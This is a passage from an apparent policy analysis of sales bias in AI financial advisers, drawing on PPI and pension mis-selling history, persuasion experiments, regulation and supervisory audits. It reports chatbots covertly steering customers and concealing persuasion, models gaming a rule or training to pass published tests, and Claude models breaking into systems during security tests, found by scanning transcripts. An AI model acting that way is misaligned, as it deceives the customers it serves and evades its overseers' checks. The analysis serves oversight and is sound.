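An AI adviser's advice can also change overnight, whereas a sales force changes over months as managers set new targets and staff come and go. Mills notes that AI models update continuously instead of on fixed release dates, so checking them before launch is not enough. If a supplier changes the underlying model, a pension provider's customers could get different advice the next day even though the provider has changed nothing.

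A PPI seller had a script and some intuition about the borrower. An AI system could learn which wording, prompts and obstacles work best on each customer and adjust them during the conversation. Mills considers this kind of personalised manipulation one of the more distinctive risks of AI, partly because it is harder to detect than a misleading web page that everyone can see.

Finally, AI advisers replace the individual salespeople who could refuse to sell a product or report the practice. A bank clerk who thinks a policy is useless can quietly tell the borrower, resign or contact the regulator. This was a weak safeguard, since PPI mis-selling went on for years even though a great many sellers could have objected. Models can refuse some instructions too, as Claude 4.5 Opus usually did when told to promote payday lenders. But the model's maker decides what it refuses, and a firm that dislikes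 the refusals can buy a different model. That leaves only the few employees who see the instructions and sales figures to object, and they may see nothing that looks wrong if the bias came from choosing the version of the model that sold the most products.

### How persuasive are current models?

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested something close to financial mis-selling. Participants in an online experiment chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as influential when participants were told it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people,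 but significantly less.

People may be more careful with their life savings than with virtual funds. Still, the experiment shows that a chatbot can talk people into a product that is worse in every respect, and that knowing about the conflict of interest did not protect them.

The e-book experiments described earlier give more detail on how the persuasion works. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated one in five books as sponsored. Participants then chose a book using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

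| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

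The accuracy figures score anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Switching from search to a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly.

The models seldom invented facts. They praised the sponsored books and linked them to the customer's tastes, but the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. This association does not prove that those tactics caused the customers' choices, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. A pension chatbot could similarly describe a tracker fund accurately in one dull sentence and a managed fund in a warm paragraph.

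General assistants rarely push for a sale unless someone tells or trains them to. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, examined 56 older conversations in which people asked GPT models for help buying something. The first reply contained recommendation language in 24 of them, but no first reply used a closing phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo".

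In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum, who runs the company behind the commercially trained AI sales agent Javo, reports a trial of it on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than that of an agent using GPT-5.2 with the same tools. On 20 sites with human chat staff, Javo converted 11.26% of the visitors it talked to and the staff converted 11.20%. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person, so a firm could afford to offer Javo to every visitor.

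This is a company's study of its own product, with no independent statistical review. It also doesn't test financial advice, because on the three financial advisory sites Javo only explained services and booked consultations. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an earlier trial on a large retail platform, which also found that a chatbot increased sales, by 16.3% according to Tannenbaum. But that chatbot replaced an automatic reply, so some of the gain may have come simply from answering customers' questions.

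### Bad advice without a sales motive

A chatbot can give poor financial advice even if nobody profits from it. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) tested how good a chatbot's advice is without a sales incentive. They asked about 1,000 American adults to write their own questions about saving and investing, put the questions to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed its answers throughout their lives.

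GPT-5.2's advice would bring most people closer to what economists recommend. Almost everyone would own diversified share funds, keep a larger savings buffer and lower their proportion of shares as they aged past 45. But the advice relied on round numbers and fixed rules, and it led people who lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it. The model also recommended more shares to men than to women. About a third of that gap came from the model's response to the stated gender, and the rest from differences in what men and women wrote.

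Models also do well at recognising scams. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared seven models with 1,201 people on 12 investment scenarios. The models were better at spotting fraud and less likely to change their assessment when the investor had already fallen for the scam.

They are weaker at fitting advice to an individual. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investment products. They then fitted statistical models to find out which facts about the client best predicted the recommended portfolio, and calculated

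concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

where each s is one fact's share of the total predictive weight. If ten facts matter equally, the result is 0.1. If one fact decides everything, it is 1. For the amount GPT-4o put into shares, the result was 0.78. In most of the models, the client's stated tolerance for risk carried 57% to 88% of the weight, while income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the most capable model tested, used the facts more evenly. Web search helped in some cases, but it also made the GPT-5.4 family's portfolios more alike.

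Ross and Lo did not count wrong answers, because there is no single correct portfolio for each client. They argue that suitable advice cannot depend on a single fact, especially one as unreliable as a person's description of their own attitude to risk. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 800 real household profiles and changed only the answer about risk, to reflect how people's answers vary when they are asked again. Changing that answer moved the recommended proportion of shares by 24 to 35 percentage points, compared with only 0.6 to 4.2 points when they repeated an identical prompt.

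Human advice is not necessarily more personal than AI advice. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites Canadian research in which the adviser's own preferences explained more of a client's portfolio than the client's age, time horizon or risk tolerance did.

### Telling poor advice from sales bias

Suppose our 52-year-old calls herself adventurous, and the pension provider's chatbot recommends its managed fund, which holds mostly shares. The advice is unsuitable because she needs the £40,000 in three years. The managed fund also earns the provider more than the tracker would, so the cause could be sales bias, or the chatbot could have relied too heavily on the word "adventurous". In the second case, it would have recommended the same fund even if that fund earned the provider less, so removing the provider's profit would not help her. The chatbot needs to ask when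 she will need the money and take account of the answer.

Models may also favour particular investments for no commercial reason. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) warns that a model's built-in preference for technology companies, for example, could override a firm's decision to focus on energy. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites research that found similar preferences for specific financial products. A chatbot could therefore keep recommending a fund even if the fund's manager has never paid anyone to promote it.

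The consumer group Which? distinguishes between an AI adviser with the wrong objective, such as maximising commission, and one that is not good enough. It adds that many customers may be uncomfortable challenging either.

The two faults can also combine. A firm that keeps whichever version of its model sells best may keep one with an accidental mistake because the mistake increases sales. A paired test could then miss the problem, because the model's recommendation would not change with the payments.

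### Would competition correct a biased adviser?

The strongest objection to the comparison with past scandals is that advice is now much easier to check. A teacher in 1989 had few ways to check what a pension salesman told her, but a customer today can ask another chatbot about a bank's recommendation in a minute. If the bank's chatbot is biased, she can find out and go elsewhere, and the bank loses business.

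Some evidence supports this. Indian insurance agents gave better advice when they thought a customer had already spoken to a rival. Asking for a neutral table also removed nearly all the sponsorship bias in the flight experiments. In Yonder's survey, most people who used AI while shopping for a financial product compared its suggestion with other sources. FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA* reports that 86% of the young investors in the FCA's July survey understood the importance of checking an AI tool's sources.

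The PPI market shows why competitors alone may not be enough. Lenders reached the borrower first, and the Competition Commission's *PPI — Final Report* (2009) found that borrowers rarely shopped around or switched. The Commission thought competition would work only if lenders could not sell PPI during the loan sale or for seven days afterwards. A chatbot in a banking app has the same advantage because it can recommend a product when the customer asks for a loan.

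A customer could check a chatbot's advice with a second chatbot more easily than PPI borrowers could check what they were told, but would first need a reason to do so. Only 22% of the people the e-book chatbot openly tried to persuade noticed any bias. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, so the experiment does not show how many would have changed their minds after a second opinion.

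The second opinion also has to be independent. Suppose a bank's chatbot wrongly recommends a transfer to 30% of customers, and they all consult a second chatbot. If the second makes the same mistake 10% of the time, independently of the first, only 3% of customers hear the bad advice twice. But if both rely on a customer's description of herself as adventurous, the second may repeat most of the first's mistakes. The chatbots may also disagree for reasons unrelated to the customer's needs. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions, which differ between companies' models.

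Customers may also find it harder to change advisers over time. An AI system that remembers someone's finances can give better answers, but Mills points out that this memory gives customers more to lose by leaving.

Competition should protect customers best where they can easily check the result, such as the interest rate on a savings account. It protects them much less in pension transfers, because a firm can win customers with a pleasant conversation years before they discover whether the advice was good. AI firms could also compete for referral fees or for a place in a popular chatbot without offering customers better products, much as insurers competed to pay sellers more.

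### What does a self-interested adviser add?

Some of the human evidence depends on advisers wanting money. The Halifax adviser who sold insurance to himself was protecting his salary, and under the decision rule for annuity brokers, they weigh their commission against the customer's loss. A chatbot has no pay or job to lose, although its owner still wants the revenue.

Other parts of human mis-selling, such as the spread of sincere bad advice, require only that sales determine which advisers and methods survive. Training an AI can make the same kind of selection much faster. Javo learned to sell without earning commission. Tannenbaum trained it by comparing pairs of sellers' replies from similar points in different conversations. The preferred reply came before progress towards a sale, such as a booking, and the rejected one came before the customer stalled or left.

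Selecting for sales did not lead to obvious mis-selling in that trial. Customers returned 4.0% of orders on sites using Javo, compared with 4.1% without any agent. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the general model's.

The company had also trained Javo on 34,000 examples of keeping to the rules, such as not offering unauthorised discounts. A version without those examples scored slightly higher on a sales test (7.13 out of 10 instead of 7.01), but passed only 58% of tasks that tested whether it followed shop policies. The finished version passed 73%, and the original model, before any sales training, passed 65%. In this case, the examples made the agent much more reliable and barely lowered its sales score. But the company could write clear rules about discounts and count returned goods within weeks. A pension provider would need to teach its chatbot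 when a transfer is unsuitable, and might wait decades to learn whether it had succeeded.

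## Would disclosure, commission bans or a duty of loyalty work for AI advisers?

Regulators have tried to weaken the link between what human advisers earn and what they recommend by making sellers disclose their commissions, banning commissions, testing whether products are worth their price, and requiring loyalty to the client. A chatbot is not paid, so each remedy would have to apply to the firm's decisions about training, instructions and releases.

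### Telling the customer about the conflict

Disclosure is popular partly because it costs little and doesn't reduce the adviser's income. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. In theory, a customer who knows that a broker earns commission can treat the recommendation with caution.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested that theory with jars of coins. In the experiment, which Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title describes in detail, 147 students acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested what it was worth. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and then made their own estimate. Estimators were paid more for accuracy. Some advisers were also paid more if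 the estimate was accurate, but others were paid more if it was high.

| What earned the adviser more | What the estimator knew about it | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | A note explained it | $16.48 |
| A high estimate | Nothing | $20.16 |
| A high estimate | A note explained it | $24.16 |

The jars held $18.16 on average, so advisers suggested $2 too much when their conflict was hidden and $6 too much when it was disclosed. The students tended to undervalue the jars, so the suggestions of advisers without a conflict are a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, disclosure roughly doubled the distortion, from $3.68 to $7.68.

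Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers who expect the listener to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Listeners generally discount biased advice too little. In a smaller experiment in the thesis, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Their answers shifted towards that figure, and a warning that its source wanted a high or low answer had no significant effect.

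The coin experiment left out much of what restrains real advisers. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions anonymously, so no adviser could build a reputation or lose a client. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory studies disagree and that in some, feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Customers get no such clue from a sincere adviser, like many of those in Canada who bought the same expensive funds as their clients.

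Disclosure can also change what sellers recommend. Indian insurance agents recommended one type of policy much less once they had to reveal their commission on it, but they switched to another whose commission was still hidden. Cain warns that advisers may rearrange their business in this way to avoid having to disclose.

### What a chatbot's label would tell her

A warning can relieve the guilt of the staff who write a model's instructions, but the model itself has no guilt to relieve. Exaggeration is a more serious risk, because training could produce it without anyone planning it.

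Suppose a customer expects a managed fund to grow by 4% a year, and gives a chatbot's forecast a weight of 80%. If the chatbot forecasts 6%, she will expect 5.6%. If a label saying that the provider profits from the sale reduces that weight to 50%, the chatbot would have to forecast 7.2% to bring her back to 5.6%. If training rewards completed sales, answers that overcome the label will score higher than answers that don't. Rules on financial forecasts would probably catch an inflated number, so the chatbot might instead learn to describe the fund more warmly and its alternatives less warmly.

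The wording of the label matters too. The 52-year-old with £40,000 in her old employer's scheme would learn almost nothing from "This assistant belongs to your pension provider", but she would learn the direction and size of the conflict from "We earn about £360 in the first year if you choose the managed fund, £160 if you choose the tracker and nothing if you stay where you are". She still would not know how far the conflict has changed the answer. The provider may not know either if the bias arose because it kept the version of its chatbot that sold the most transfers.

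Disclosure labels alone seem unlikely to achieve much. In the e-book and index-fund experiments, telling people about the conflict of interest reduced the chatbot's influence only slightly or not at all. A firm could weaken a label further by putting it in the terms and conditions, or by routing the payment through a partner whose adverts carry no label. Disclosure to a regulator looks more useful, because a specialist can compare the payments with thousands of recommendations.

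### Banning the payment

From the start of 2013, British advisers who recommended investments or pensions to the public could no longer take commission from the provider on new sales. They had to agree a fee with the client instead. The same reform, the Retail Distribution Review, also raised the qualifications advisers needed.

The consultancy Europe Economics evaluated the reform for the FCA in 2014 and found that sales had shifted from products that used to pay high commission to those that had paid little or none, which is what a ban on biased payments should achieve. It also found that product charges had fallen by at least as much as the old commission, although some customers were paying more for advice. The new qualifications arrived at the same time, so the ban may not explain all of the improvement.

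Direct evidence on the quality of advice came in 2017, when the FCA checked 1,142 pieces of pension and investment advice from 656 firms and reported that 93% were suitable. There is no comparable earlier figure, so this shows that the market was healthy but not how much the ban had improved it.

British Steel workers received much worse advice in the same year. The 2013 commission ban had removed the reward for choosing one product over another. It did not cover contingent charging, because the client paid the fee rather than the provider, so advisers were still rewarded for making a sale.

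The FCA addressed that reward in October 2020 by requiring advisers on defined-benefit transfers to charge the same whether they recommend transferring or staying, with exceptions for some clients in serious ill health or financial hardship. Advisers still have a reason to recommend transferring, because they can then charge an annual fee for looking after the money. The FCA therefore also required them to consider the client's current workplace pension as a destination, which would normally involve no such fee. Transfers have since fallen, but rising interest rates also cut the sums that schemes offered to people who left, so it is hard to say how much the ban contributed.

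The main drawback of the 2013 ban was that people with modest savings found it harder to get advice. Several banks closed or shrank their advice services. In 2016 the Treasury and the FCA reported that the share of advice firms asking for a portfolio of more than £100,000 had risen from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. Europe Economics had found little sign of a shortage in 2014, when most advisers said they could take on more clients, but spare capacity doesn't help people who can't afford the fee. This objection is weaker for AI because a conversation can cost a few pence, so a firm could fund impartial advice with a small flat fee.

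### Separating the insurance from the loan

With payment protection insurance (PPI), regulators restricted the product and when it could be sold, rather than the commission. In 2009 the FSA pressed lenders to stop selling single-premium policies with unsecured loans. The Competition Commission then banned single premiums and barred lenders from selling PPI during the loan sale or for seven days afterwards, unless the borrower came back and asked for it after a day. Barclays challenged the waiting period, and the rules took full effect only in 2012. By then most large lenders had stopped selling PPI, so nobody learned how well the waiting period works.

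Software could enforce such a gap very reliably. A bank could block its chatbot from mentioning insurance in any conversation about a loan and for a week afterwards, without relying on the self-restraint of staff who earn sales bonuses. But a chatbot could also exploit the exception. A day later, it might ask the borrower how she would cope if she lost her job, leading her to raise the subject of insurance herself. An AI version of the rule would have to cover such questions, as well as messages the bank schedules for the eighth day.

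### A commission ban for training

The closest AI equivalent to the 2013 ban would prohibit a firm from using revenue to choose training examples, set the reward signal or decide which version to release. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a related proposal for regular independent audits of AI advertising systems, strict separation between the staff who optimise adverts and those who align the model, and an explicit ban on paid influence over chatbots.

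Banning revenue from training would still let the firm use other measures that rise with revenue, such as retention, which sounds friendly to customers. Suppose the pension provider scores each conversation by whether the person is a customer a year later. Someone who sensibly leaves her money in her old scheme never becomes a customer, so the good advice to stay scores zero. If 90% of those who transfer are still there after a year, and each of them is worth two of the penalty units in the earlier training example, recommending a transfer scores 1.8 units on average. By the odds formula, training on this score, which includes no revenue figure, would raise the share of people the chatbot tells to move from 10% to about 40%, assuming that they all follow its advice.

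Scoring a chatbot on retention would bias its advice to existing customers in the opposite direction. If a customer asked whether a cheaper provider would suit her better, the chatbot would score well by persuading her to stay.

The same problem arises when managers choose between versions. In the earlier example of ten system prompts, choosing by conversion would typically produce about 21 more unsuitable transfers per 1,000 customers than choosing at random. If the provider instead chose by a retention figure that had a correlation of 0.5 with conversion and no other connection to mis-selling, the expected increase would still be about 10 per 1,000.

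Other innocent-looking measures could do similar damage:

| Measure | How it could favour unsuitable sales |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the end of the conversation | A customer who already likes the managed fund enjoys hearing that she is right |
| Share of conversations that reach the end | A question about guaranteed pensions makes some people give up |
| Time spent with the chatbot | "Stay where you are" is a short conversation |
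| Few complaints in the first year | Someone who loses a guaranteed income may not notice until retirement |

A regulator could not list every such proxy in advance, so it would do better to list the measures a firm may use, such as whether the chatbot asked about existing guarantees, and whether qualified reviewers who don't know the profit margins agree with its recommendation. This would cost more than counting sales. It would also rule out some harmless uses of commercial data, such as dropping a version of the chatbot because customers found it confusing, unless the firm could show that the advice had not got worse.

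The pay of the people who run the chatbot matters too. A product manager whose bonus depends on pension transfers has a reason to prefer the version that sells more of them, whatever the official test measures. An obvious extension of the FSA's 2013 guidance on incentives would be for firms to stop basing pay on the chatbot's sales for anyone who approves its releases.

Firms could also shift the conflict of interest from commission to other sources of income. Many automated investment services charge a percentage of the client's assets instead of taking commission, but Feng and colleagues point out that these services may still favour their owner's funds, share revenue with affiliates or steer clients towards premium services. The 2013 ban also didn't cover firms that sold annuities without giving advice, so they could go on taking commission. A chatbot's owner could similarly insist that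 it provides only information.

### Judging products and outcomes

The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. What they charge must be reasonable for the benefits the customer gets, which the regulator calls fair value. A firm may still earn commission, but it must be able to justify the result.

A value test can help halt sales of a poor-value product, as the recent case of guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance shows. GAP insurance covers the difference between what a motor insurer pays for a written-off car and what the owner paid or still owes. FCA figures showed that insurers were paying out only about 6% of premiums in claims, and some paid up to 70% of the premium in commission to those involved in the sale. In February 2024, after pressure from the regulator, firms with about 80% of the market agreed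 to suspend sales. Lenders sold PPI for years, although it was also poor value.

A value test does not depend on how a product is sold, so it would apply equally to products sold by a chatbot. A provider that tuned its chatbot for customer retention instead of revenue would still have to justify the price of an expensive fund.

It would catch fewer cases in which a reasonable product goes to the wrong person. The pension provider's managed fund might be fair value at 0.9% a year for savers who want its strategy, but it could still be a terrible place for a defined-benefit pension or for money the customer needs in three years. The Duty's requirements on customers' needs and understanding cover such cases in principle, but applying them to a chatbot would require the firm to examine who bought the fund and what advice they received, as well as whether the fund was worth the price.

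Mills thinks the Duty applies straightforwardly when AI supports a human decision, but less easily as AI takes over more of the task. If an agent makes thousands of small financial decisions, a customer's consent, given once at the start, may mean little, and she may lose money before she notices. AI pricing could also make it harder to tell useful personalisation from charging some people more for nothing extra. For example, a chatbot could offer a lower fee only to customers who seem likely to leave. The average price might then pass a value test even though the least alert customers paid the most.

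The FCA has said it will rely on the Duty and its rules on senior managers' accountability to regulate AI. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the regulator plans no change to either regime, but expects to publish examples of good and poor practice in late 2026 and to review the regulatory perimeter. The perimeter may matter more, because a general chatbot that earns referral fees can influence a pension decision without owing the customer this duty. Mills warns that paid placement and preferential routing could become established before regulators catch up.

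### A duty of loyalty

American courts and regulators have imposed fiduciary duties on some advisers. The comparison of annuity sales across state borders suggests that these duties improved brokers' recommendations even while they earned commission. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes a similar standard for conversational AI.

Erickson argues that when companies design a chatbot to appear attentive, remember personal details and offer opinions, they invite people to treat it as an adviser, so it should carry an adviser's obligations. It would have to act in good faith for the user, protect their private information and deal openly with conflicts of interest. If a platform had received money from payday lenders, for instance, it would have to disclose this to a user who asked about small-business loans. If a conflict was serious enough, the chatbot could decline to advise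 and explain why. Companies could still care about engagement, but only where it did not harm the user.

Erickson argues that the law can impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that design and deploy a chatbot. This is a reply to the objection that a chatbot is a tool, which can't owe anyone loyalty and has no assets to pay damages or licence to lose. The reply is convincing on this point, because the law already holds companies responsible for duties that they can perform only through employees and machines.

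Placing the duty on the firm can also avoid the need to prove intent. In the example of the ten system prompts, nobody at the provider wanted to mislead customers, so a court would find no dishonest employee. But under traditional fiduciary law in England, a trustee who makes an unauthorised profit from the position must generally hand it over, even if the trustee acted honestly. Under a similar rule for chatbots, liability would depend on whether the firm had profited from a conflict of interest that the customer had not agreed to, not on what the model or its developers intended.

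The weak point is consent, because a fiduciary can usually keep a profit if the client agrees to it with full knowledge of the facts. Firms would therefore ask customers to tick a box. Erickson's proposal also accepts disclosure as one way of handling a conflict, which brings back the problem with the coin jars. A stronger version would not let customers consent to certain conflicts, including any payment that depends on which retirement product they choose.

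Loyalty is also harder to define for a general assistant than for a broker. Erickson concedes that an overprotective chatbot could override what an adult wants, and argues that chatbots should warn and inform without acting as a moral authority. Loyalty is somewhat easier to define in financial advice. If a customer insists on a risky fund after hearing the case against it, a loyal adviser can respect that, but recommending the fund because it pays the adviser more is disloyal under any version of the duty.

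A provider that sells only its own funds would struggle to meet a full duty of loyalty, since the best advice may be to buy from someone else. It could narrow its chatbot's role and tell customers plainly that the chatbot can explain the provider's funds but cannot advise on whether to transfer. This would be honest, but it could leave people without the advice they most need. Firms might also use the narrow description to avoid the duty while the chatbot kept nudging customers to transfer, so the chatbot would have to be judged by what it does in conversation.

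### What AI companies promise

Developers of general models already publish rules on how their models should behave, and some concern money. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* barred the company's models from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". Neither users nor the firms that build on the models could override this rule. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading. The model should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough, without pushing the paid one.

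The ban did not cover the revenue of a firm that builds its own service on the model. In another example, the model should comply when a shop tells it not to bring up other stores or their products, and to steer customers who ask about them back to the shop's own. OpenAI explained that it gives such firms broad latitude because those that restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. With PPI, the lender reached the borrower first and few people shopped around, which gives reason to doubt that competition would work this way in finance. The pension provider could issue the same instruction, and its chatbot would then never mention unprompted that a former employer's scheme might be the best place for the money.

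OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI still sets the boundaries within which firms that build on its models direct their own applications. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Honesty and human agency should count against misleading a pension customer, but a firm can still decide a great deal about what its chatbot discusses.

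Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, firms that deploy Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against the basic interests of the users it is talking to. Claude also should not value Anthropic's commercial success for its own sake. This gives the pension customer somewhat more protection on paper, although Claude must judge when an ordinary sales instruction works against her basic interests. In the flight-booking experiments, Claude 4.5 Opus promoted sponsors less often than most models, but it almost never told customers about the sponsorship.

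Outsiders can check some of these promises by testing the models. Alongside *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI released test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible, with a few examples for each. The company acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec. Anyone could adapt the example about upgrading by varying the user's needs and budget and counting how often the model recommends the paid plan. But a few published scenarios give only a rough idea of how well a model follows a rule, and a company could train its models to pass them.

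Other promises concern decisions inside the company, which no one can confirm by talking to the model. OpenAI describes its rule on revenue partly as a commitment about its intentions. It promises to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help the user. To check that, an auditor would need the reward signals, the results of live trials and the figures managers saw before each release.

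Published promises can still have legal force. The SEC's case against Schwab, for example, depended on what the company had told its customers. An AI company that says it does not tune its answers for revenue, and then does, could face a similar case if a regulator or an employee found records of the tuning.

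## How could a supervisor detect sales bias in an AI adviser?

A ban on tuning for revenue, or a duty of loyalty, does little good unless a supervisor can tell when a firm has broken it. Supervisors of human sellers read files, listened to calls, inspected pay schemes and sent in undercover customers, and each method caught things the others missed.

### What worked on human sellers

The usual way to detect mis-selling was to read sales files. In 1993, this method showed that nine in ten British pension transfer files lacked evidence of substantial compliance. But sellers write the files, and they won't record that they forgot to mention an exclusion. In its review of 22 firms' pay schemes, the FSA also criticised checks on whether sellers had followed the firm's sales guidelines rather than whether customers had ended up with poor results.

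Recordings preserve what the seller said, and without one the FSA would probably not have caught staff planning to overcharge a customer to reach a target. Face-to-face sales were harder to monitor, and few firms had fully considered what their sellers might be saying to customers in person.

A supervisor can spot a problem in a pay scheme before any customer complains. One firm in the review offered up to £10,000 to each of the first 21 sellers to reach a target, so an inspector could predict a surge in sales without reading any files. The scheme doesn't show which sellers gave in to the temptation to rush sales, but cancellations are one clue. At another firm, a seller earned a £40,000 bonus even after the firm had clawed back £19,000, and the firm could not show that it was properly tracking why customers had cancelled.

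One firm relied on watching sales conversations during staff assessments. The FSA thought this was useful for checking competence but unlikely to reveal mis-selling motivated by money, because "staff know they are being assessed".

Mystery shopping avoids that problem. In 2012 the FSA sent undercover customers with money to invest to six large banks and building societies, and published the results the following February in *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector*. In 11% of the 231 visits, it had concerns that the advice was unsuitable. In another 15%, the adviser had not gathered enough information to make sure the advice was suitable. About three-quarters of the shoppers got good advice. One of the banks, Santander UK, later paid a £12.4 million fine for failings the exercise helped uncover.

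With 231 visits, chance could move the 11% figure by about four points either way. If the FSA divided the visits evenly, each firm had about 38, and a firm with a true rate of 11% could easily have had between one and eight bad visits. The exercise was therefore good evidence about the six firms as a group but weak evidence for ranking them. It also couldn't show how much of the bad advice was due to pay, because no adviser's pay changed during the exercise.

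### Inspecting how the firm built the chatbot

An AI adviser's reward signal is the closest thing it has to a salesperson's pay scheme. A supervisor would ask the pension provider for the scoring code, the instructions to human raters, the rule for choosing training transcripts and the system prompt. The supervisor could then work out what the chatbot scores for each outcome without reading any conversations. If telling a customer to stay in her old pension scheme always scores zero, the provider has built the equivalent of pure commission.

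A reward model is harder to read because nobody wrote down what it rewards, but an inspector can test it directly. The inspector takes 200 customers who experts agree should not transfer their pensions and writes two equally clear answers for each, one advising the customer to stay and the other to transfer. The reward model should almost never score the advice to transfer higher.

The provider may not have all of these records. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) cites a Bank of England and FCA survey on how much of the AI in firms' more important systems comes from outside suppliers. *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (MLex, 2026) reports that the FCA, after working with around 140 firms, called it a "challenge" for them to assess whether suppliers' AI fits their own approach to risk.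 A supervisor could still inspect the prompt, the product list and any fine-tuning the provider did itself, but might have to test the rest from outside.

A supervisor could also examine how the provider chose which version to release. In the earlier example of ten system prompts, an inspector who read only version 9 would find an instruction to give suitable advice. An inspector who saw all ten versions and the figures managers had would find that the provider released the one with the highest conversion rate. A longer release history would give better evidence. If managers chose from four candidates at each of 20 releases without regard to sales, they would pick the best-selling one about five times. If they picked it 16 times, the inspector could conclude that they were choosing by conversion rate or by something closely tied to it. That could be harmless if the best-selling versions also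 gave the best advice, so the inspector would need to grade the rejected versions for suitability too.

With an AI adviser, the supervisor can review conversation logs instead of a seller's notes. The supervisor should draw the sample itself, at random, and include conversations that ended without a sale. It can also sample risky cases separately, such as customers with guaranteed pensions who later transferred them. Reviewers then compare the advice with the facts each customer gave and with what happened next, including cancellations, exit charges and complaints. For recent pension sales, they would have to rely on early signs, such as whether the chatbot asked about guarantees before recommending a transfer.

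AI can read far more logs than human inspectors could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the automated search that selected those transcripts had missed a set containing a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding any more incidents as serious.

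Sales bias would be harder to search for in this way than a web address, because a question that the chatbot never asked leaves nothing in the transcript to find. The missed incident is also a reason not to let the firm decide which conversations the supervisor sees.

All of these checks go out of date when the chatbot changes. The supervisor could require new tests whenever the supplier updates the model or the provider edits the prompt or product list. Some test cases should stay the same so that results are comparable, and others should be new and secret so that the provider can't train the chatbot to pass.

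### A paired test, worked through

Suppose our 52-year-old customer has decided to move her £40,000 and asks the provider's chatbot which fund to choose. For this test, the managed fund holds much the same shares as the tracker but charges 0.9% a year instead of 0.4%, so it is a dominated product.

The tester makes two copies of the chatbot, identical except for one line in the provider's internal product data. In one copy, the tracker's manager pays the provider £360 for each new customer and the managed fund's manager pays £160. In the other, the payments are swapped. The funds' charges, holdings and descriptions stay the same.

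A second AI model plays the customer, working from a fixed sheet of facts about her age, savings and plans. Each conversation starts afresh, with no memory of earlier ones, and the software assigns conversations to the two copies in random order. Someone who doesn't know which copy produced a conversation records the final recommendation. The invented results might look like this:

| | Tracker pays the provider more | Managed fund pays the provider more |
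|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 435 | 435 |
| Managed fund recommended | 22 (5.1%) | 44 (10.1%) |
| Any other answer | 413 | 391 |

The chatbot recommends the worse fund 5.1% of the time even when doing so earns the provider less, so that is its ordinary error rate. Only the extra five points are evidence of sales bias. If payment made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about one test in 200. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 8.6 points, so the test gives good evidence of bias but only a rough idea of its size. If the true gap is five points, a chatbot that advised 100,000 customers like her would give about 5,000 of them bad advice because of the payment.

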